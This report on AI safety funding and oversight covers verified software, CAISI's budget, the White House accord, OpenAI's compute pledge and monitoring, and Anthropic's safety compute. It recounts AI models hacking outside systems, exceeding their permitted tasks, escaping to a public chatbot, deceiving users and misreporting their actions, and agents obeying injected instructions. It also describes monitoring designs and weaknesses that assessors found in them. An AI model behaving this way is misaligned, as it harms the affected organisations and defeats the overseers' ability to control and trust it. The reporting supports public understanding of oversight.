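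AI has since greatly reduced the human work needed to write proofs. *lf-lean*, from the software verification company Theorem, describes how AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another. People spent about two days on the translation, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, most of it written by machine, is about 13 million lines long, 65 times the length of the original seL4 proof.

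In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and wrote a proof for the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes, a size that ordinary testing would be unlikely to cover.

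The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates the AI's achievement, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, whereas a library that never crashes may still give wrong answers. The new proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a simulated environment. Even so, they support ARIA's decision to cancel the machine-learning competition, since AI companies produced capable proof-writing models within a year without the £18 million.

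When proofs are easy to produce, the choice of specification matters more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software should have followed. When researchers supplied the rule, a Claude model that wrote informal correctness proofs found all 21. When the model had to infer the rule from the code, it found eight. AI is improving at this too. A newer model using a different method, code review, found 15 without being told the rules. But code contains more clues to what its designers wanted than a power grid or a hospital does. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

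Errors can also occur in code that a proof does not cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tried to break a verified version of zlib, a program for compressing data. jmason (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes the finding that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code but exposed two bugs in parts the proofs did not cover. One was in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language used for the proofs.

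A proof may also fail to describe the program that people run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) covers a tool for proving which AI model wrote a given reply. The tool's developers do not promise that their paper, formal proof and working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Verified software can still be useful. Ammann points to an earlier American military programme in which verified components withstood sustained attack by expert hackers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, now runs ARIA. Adoption may be a larger problem. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor warns that organisations can be slow to replace software that appears to work.

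The 2026 results mostly concern the verifier, the component that AI companies have commercial reasons to improve. A world model is comparatively easy to build for software, because engineers design processors to follow exact rules. The programme originally targeted AI systems that act in the physical world, where people must discover the rules and decide which outcomes are acceptable. Ammann still hopes to reach such systems as the tools mature, and ARIA may extend a few of the nine application projects. But without the second round, the programme may end in 2027 before anyone has used a gatekeeper to control a working grid.

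## United States federal programmes

Most frontier labs are American, but the federal government has no single budget for AI safety. The easiest spending to identify is on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office that tests frontier models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Congress allotted CAISI $10 million for 2026, and the administration has requested $27 million for 2027. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) also fund safety research, mostly within larger AI budgets. In 2026 the Trump administration began to take more interest in the risks, but it relied mainly on voluntary commitments that companies fund themselves.

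### From safety institute to standards centre

Joe Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to lead federal work on AI safety and trust. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the office would now concentrate on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make the office permanent by law, says many of its functions stayed the same.

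Like its British counterpart, CAISI tests unreleased models only with the companies' consent. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. The agreements cover tests before release and joint research on security. CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities.

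One of those priorities is comparing American models with Chinese ones. In autumn 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Among other things, it tested whether AI agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on, such as an order to send a user's password to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on the American models tested. This finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, and it also helps American companies promote theirs.

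Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from releasing model assessments. Two months earlier, the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. Transformer also notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing, because CAISI may share its findings privately with companies or security agencies, but outsiders now have little else to judge it by.

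### CAISI's budget

The table combines figures from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. US federal fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year. An obligation is a binding order or contract, so it is closer to actual spending than a budget, although payment may come later.

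| Fiscal year | CAISI budget | Budget for all NIST work on AI | Obligations for all NIST work on AI | Full-time equivalent staff on AI at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | – | – | – |
| 2025 | $10 million | $51.0 million | $38.2 million | 67 |
| 2026 | $10 million | $56.0 million | $70.0 million (planned) | 82 |
| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | $73.0 million | $73.0 million (planned) | 111 |

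In 2025 NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI budget. It planned to catch up in 2026, partly with money left from earlier years. The budget also covers work other than safety, such as developing ways to measure how well AI systems perform.

For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and allowed no more than $10 million of it for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Transformer counts half of that loan and puts CAISI's resources for the year at about $15 million. It estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

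For 2027 the administration wants to cut NIST's budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. AI is the only programme whose funding would increase. NIST requests an extra $16 million for CAISI, which would raise its budget from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, apparently because it includes an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work.

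About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models' abilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would fund research and published evaluations aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST names cyber-attacks and chemical and biological threats as subjects for testing. It does not mention loss of control in its case for the money, although tests of hacking ability are also relevant to that risk. Its goals also include faster innovation and American dominance of the AI market, so only part of the increase is clearly safety spending.

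The money would create 34 posts, including five for scientists who evaluate AI and two for specialists in offensive hacking. None of the planned salaries exceeds $169,279. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more at a private company. He hopes to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". Salaries account for less than a quarter of the first year's increase, because NIST expects to fill the posts gradually and also needs contractors and equipment.

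NIST expects CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. That is about $4 million per additional report, but the money would also pay for other work, such as private warnings to companies, which can be worth more than public reports. The forecast also depends on CAISI being allowed to publish. NIST submitted its request in April, two months before the administration stopped the assessments.

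Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House science committee has approved Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise spending of $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a budget law.

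Obernolte believes that CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that sum while the committee was working on the bill, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount, according to FedScoop. Transformer's sources attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the larger sum. CAISI's small budget therefore results more from procedure and low priority than from open opposition.

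### Research grants and the AI Action Plan

The federal grant scheme most explicitly aimed at AI safety was NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which took applications in 2023 and 2024. It was worth $20 million over two years, part of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023, NSF announced $10.9 million for the first group of projects.

The programme covered systems that learn from data and are used where mistakes are dangerous, such as on roads and in hospitals. Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples, which reveals little about how it will behave in conditions the examples do not cover. NSF wanted methods that test a whole system under realistic but deliberately pessimistic conditions and give evidence of safety with a stated level of confidence. It also asked for ways to detect when a system had encountered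 something its designers never anticipated. The programme's aim was close to that of Britain's Safeguarded AI, but it had about a quarter of the money and insisted less on formal proof.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the earlier programme in which verified helicopter software withstood expert hackers. Several of its later programmes concern the reliability of AI:

- Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception studied defences against inputs that an enemy designs to fool a model, such as a pattern that makes a camera misread a vehicle.
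- AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and cannot do.
- SABER, which tests military AI, trains specialists to attack such systems before an enemy does.
- The AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It ended in August 2025, when the winning team received $4 million.

The first three are meant to give soldiers reliable systems, and the last is meant to improve resilience. A method for making a drone's vision harder to fool could also make civilian AI safer, but DARPA does not choose its projects for that reason.

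In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a DARPA-led programme, with help from CAISI and NSF, on AI interpretability, control and robustness. The plan says developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to trust where lives are at stake. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model. Control, as the plan uses the term, means keeping a system within the limits its operators set. Robustness means that a system keeps working properly when someone tries to make it fail. The plan also proposes events at which academics would search AI systems for weaknesses.

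This request was notable because the administration had just removed "safety" from the name of its testing office. The Insurance Journal opinion article *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) still objected that the plan ignored how much harder it would become to understand AI systems more capable than today's.

The White House attached no sum to the recommendation. The first budget that Congress passed afterwards, for 2026, left CAISI at $10 million. NIST's request for an increase in 2027 cites the plan, but the money is for testing models and publishing the results, not for research into interpretability or control. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (April 2026), members of the House asked their colleagues to fully fund NIST's AI work, including its work on interpretability, but named no amount for interpretability.

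Universities may find federal money harder to get. The administration requested $655.2 million for AI research at NSF in 2027, less than NSF planned to spend in 2025. That sum covers all AI research, and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) has no separate figure for safety. The request would cut NSF's total budget by 55 per cent, and NSF estimates that the share of proposals it funds would fall from 18 to 7 per cent. Congress may well refuse, as it rejected a similar cut for 2026 and reduced NSF's budget by less than 4 per cent, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

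### The executive order of June 2026

Trump began his second term by telling officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes how his administration then treated AI as a race with China that a hands-off policy would help it win. The hacking abilities of new models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, made that policy harder to sustain. The administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

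On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security that invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the order also directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of hacking ability and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats. The White House had cancelled a signing ceremony in May after David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected to the plan for voluntary reviews.

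An executive order cannot appropriate money, so agencies have to do this work with funds that Congress has already provided. The companies also have costs, because someone at each one has to take responsibility for submitting the model and handling the results (Goryachev 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

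### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By September several companies had admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five represented companies that train frontier models: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The sixth was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI. That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

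Business Standard explains the accord's four layers of control. Each creates costs for the company but none for the government.

| Layer | What the company agrees to do | What it has to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Engineers and compute |
| Internal oversight | Have a team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Wages |
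| External review | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Fees, and staff time to help the auditor |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from both sets of reviewers | Directors' time |

News reports of the accord mention no public money, and Trump could not have appropriated any by signing it. The accord also sets no minimum for company spending. Frontier labs already monitor their models and employ safety teams, so some signatories may need to spend little more than before.

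The third layer could make the most difference, because it would involve people who do not answer to the company's managers. But the government will not appoint the auditors, and the accord has no common method for testing. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could reduce this problem if the standards are strict.

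The accord is not legally enforceable, though it allows for its measures to become law later. Mascellino reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting without signing, even though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work.

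### Five billion dollars for AI in science

In July 2026, the White House pledged $5 billion to promote the use of AI in government-backed research. The money is for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). It supports the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

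The $5 billion pledge for the use of AI in science is 500 times CAISI's 2026 allocation and about 185 times the budget requested for 2027. The pledge may cover more than one year, so the annual gap could be smaller. Not all of it is new money, since NSF, NASA and other agencies will have to provide it while total federal research funding is set to fall. Scientific instruments and computing facilities would also be expected to cost more than a testing office. Still, the administration made the pledge while CAISI, which tests frontier models for national security threats, was relying partly on a loan.

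### Should companies police themselves?

The administration mainly argues that rules delaying American models would let China, which has less interest in American safety, take the lead. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", and he has rejected calls for a slower pace, such as July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter from employees of AI companies. Kratsios adds that different rules in every state would favour the largest companies, which can best afford lawyers (Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*). The White House has proposed overriding state AI laws with federal policy, without creating a new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*.

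It is reasonable to object to a patchwork of state laws, but a single national rule would avoid one just as well as having no rule. The argument about China is stronger against long mandatory delays than against a test that takes a few weeks. It is no reason to keep CAISI small, because a better-funded office could finish its tests sooner and learn more about Chinese models. Kratsios himself agrees that CAISI needs more resources.

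Self-policing has some advantages, since the companies know their models best and a break-in by one of their models damages their reputation. But the accord followed a series of failures in the kind of internal control it asks companies to maintain. Obernolte cited OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as a reason to strengthen CAISI.

Critics also want CAISI to have more authority. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that money alone would not help much while companies and officials have no legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. One draft bill would have CAISI license independent auditors and require frontier companies to use one, though companies could still ignore the auditor's advice. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department, because the Department of Commerce exists to promote economic growth.

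A binding law would also face a technical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or even a model's ability to help with biological weapons. The proposal would leave CAISI to develop them later, together with the companies whose models it would measure. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber-attacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Voluntary audits need agreed measurement methods just as much, because an auditor without a reliable test cannot tell whether a company's controls work.

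## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute, and its later safety costs

The White House accord lets each company decide how much to spend on its own safeguards. Three years earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had promised to use 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later it closed the team it had created for this work, and people familiar with the work said the team never received anything close to that amount. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took on other safety costs, including new monitoring, pauses in training and a shelved model.

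### A fifth of a fixed amount

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive within the decade and hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the new Superalignment team. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

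The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so later purchases did not increase it. The company also did not specify when it would provide the compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth.

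The table uses invented figures, not estimates of OpenAI's growth, for a company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its total every year. The last three columns show the safety share of each year's total under the three readings. For late delivery, the table assumes 2 units a year and then 14.

| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units a year, then 14 |
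|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The most generous reading gives only 2 per cent over the whole period, or about 5 per cent if the total doubled each year instead of tripling.

A small share of compute can still support a lot of research, and an experiment that needs 20 units of compute still needs 20 after the company grows. But alignment researchers often want to study the newest models, which take more compute to train and run, so a fixed amount of compute supports fewer of those experiments each year.

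### The plan to automate alignment research

Developers commonly align chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, whose safety human reviewers could not reliably judge.

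OpenAI's solution was to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to run it on a much larger scale. Leike argued that nobody yet needed to know how to align a system far beyond human ability. Researchers had to align only the next generation of models, which was a much easier problem. The plan had three steps:

1. **Train the automated researcher.** AI systems would help people evaluate work that was too difficult to judge unaided. The team would also study how models apply what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise.
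2. **Validate it.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. **Test it under stress.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught them.

OpenAI pledged compute rather than money because its plan was for AI systems to do most of the research, and the number of chips would then limit progress more than the number of staff. But people would have to trust an AI system's work on how to make AI systems trustworthy. The stress tests were meant to reduce this problem, although a model that researchers deliberately misaligned may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned without anyone noticing.

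In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for humans, who would one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Kahn's source said a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The project also offered $10 million in outside grants, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Schmidt reportedly provided at least half, which would put OpenAI's contribution at $5 million or less. Academic laboratories, non-profit groups and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for living costs and half for compute and research. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, because one aim was to attract newcomers to the field.

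### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute and that the team instead received far less through the ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between revisions, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Most of the six thought the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. One said the problem had existed from the start.

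All six spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But the six agreed on the main point, Leike supported part of their account under his own name, and former employees risked losing valuable shares if they criticised the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised to keep improving safety work. They said they would emphasise testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. Fortune (2024) lists eight other researchers who left, including the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, who later briefly directed CAISI.

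That summer five senators asked OpenAI, in a letter that the Office of Senator Schatz published, what steps it was taking to keep its promise or, if it did not intend to keep it, what share of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company still upheld its promise and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. He did not say how much compute that work had received. Altman posted that at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources" would go to "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV (2024) reports. He left out the words "secured to date", so readers could easily take the figure for a share of all OpenAI's compute.

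OpenAI's 2023 announcement did say that it expected many teams to contribute. But it pledged the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT as separate. Kwon's answer is therefore fair about who could use the compute, but it includes uses that the pledge did not cover.

The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge on its most literal reading. In the example above, providing all 20 units in the final year would take less than 1 per cent of that year's compute. But it would come too late for the team's original plan to solve the problem by July 2027.

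### What the new 20 per cent measures

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a second figure of 20 per cent. It estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring used extra compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens when customers use it and during some kinds of training, when the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The figure is not a share of OpenAI's total compute, and it varies greatly between kinds of work.

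Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of compute in a month, 400 of them for inference, and monitors 150 of those 400. Monitoring would then need about 30 more units, raising the company's total by 3 per cent. If the company monitored all its inference, the increase would be 8 per cent.

Inexpensive detectors first check all the monitored activity, and more thorough AI investigators then examine whatever looks suspicious. In the most serious cases, staff receive an alert and are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Using the more expensive checks only on suspicious activity costs much less than having a second large model examine everything.

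Before the incident OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other runs in which models could use tools. By November it was monitoring frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The total cost has therefore probably risen, even if the overhead is still about 20 per cent of the compute being monitored. OpenAI says it will not charge customers for the monitoring, according to Constantin's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026).

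Monitoring is a running cost of operating powerful models safely. It reduces the risk from the models in use, but only while the monitors are running. Alignment research, if it succeeds, produces methods that also work on later models and that other companies can adopt. A company could spend heavily on monitoring for years without learning how to build a model that needs less of it.

Monitoring takes more compute as the monitored activity grows, while a pledge based on OpenAI's 2023 compute becomes a smaller share of the company's total each year. In the invented examples, monitoring at 3 per cent of total compute would use about four times the share provided in the pledge's final year on the most generous reading. Under Altman's wider wording, OpenAI might be able to count the monitoring towards the pledge.

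Monitoring and research overlap somewhat, because researchers can learn from records of misbehaviour which problems to work on, and monitoring depends on research to remain effective. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company said in August that it was also investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but it named no sum or share of compute.

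### Paused training and a shelved model

In August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold for longer. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research and safety, said researchers could not proceed with affected work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

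The company described the cost of the changes as "great" but gave no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that the compute for investigating the Hugging Face incident alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. CAISI's entire budget for the year was $10 million. The cost of the pauses is harder to estimate because smaller training runs and product work continued and could have used some of the idle chips. The main loss from the pauses was probably time, which safety budgets don't include.

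OpenAI paused training again in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from American government websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). It promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

In another incident that month, a model in training that OpenAI had meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. The new monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. More compute for monitors would not have made that response faster.

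On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests the model deceived users more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model's greater persistence on difficult tasks made it more useful but could also lead it to carry on when it should have asked for permission.

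Shelving a release costs a company sales and may waste some of the compute used for training. It is also stronger evidence of a working safety process than a budget figure, because the company gave up something it wanted. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was still available after the decision. Mint notes that OpenAI had rated that model's hacking ability as "critical", and that Britain's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

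OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied similar standards. It has proposed common standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. The argument is reasonable, though a company could also use it as an excuse to do less until its rivals agree.

### Outside assessors with limited access

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will study its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitment to external review under the White House accord. The details in the table come from the company's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

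| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run at first; the two sides have yet to settle the scope of a broader study of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
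| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

In a pilot between July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher on a short visit to OpenAI, and the two found several weaknesses in its monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

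The money involved may be small. METR explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. The larger burdens on OpenAI are staff time, compute and the risk that trade secrets will leak. Assessors also need access most. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face incident spent only six days on site and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

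Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

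Apollo has some protection for its independence, because OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its two public reports but may not ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments are therefore unlikely to show how much of the compute OpenAI promised in 2023 has gone to alignment.

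### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced the assessments, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Legally, he claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

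Bonta's office says the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 incidents, and that OpenAI had assured the public it kept its tests under strict control and constant oversight. The office also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested these allegations.

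Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour. It had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified.

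The similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support Pusateri's last point, although a failing common to an industry can still be negligent. OpenAI's spending since July is weak evidence either way, because the case mainly concerns what it did before the attack. Its admission that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools is more relevant. This supports the claim that the safeguards had gaps, but does not show that the company left those gaps for the sake of growth.

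Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely and to pay for its violations, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. A penalty would punish past conduct, so it would not count as safety spending. An order on testing could matter more, because it might oblige OpenAI to keep paying for safeguards it can now cut at will.

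## Anthropic's published share of compute for safety

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work during one week in July. At the company's recent rate of spending, that share would be worth roughly $400 million a quarter. The figure leaves out wages and depends on how Anthropic classifies its own work. OpenAI, by contrast, promised a share of its compute to safety but has not said how much it delivered.

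### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute sample ran from 13 to 20 July 2026. Soni reports for Reuters that safety work received about 6 per cent of all compute for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the compute for research carried out by AI.

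News organisations disagree about what the 12 per cent measures. Mint and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) agree with Soni that it is safety's share of AI-led research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says it is AI-led research's share of all research compute, which would make it a measure of automation rather than safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6 and 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", but the safety work included more than monitoring, and the percentages are shares of research compute, not of all the company's computing resources.

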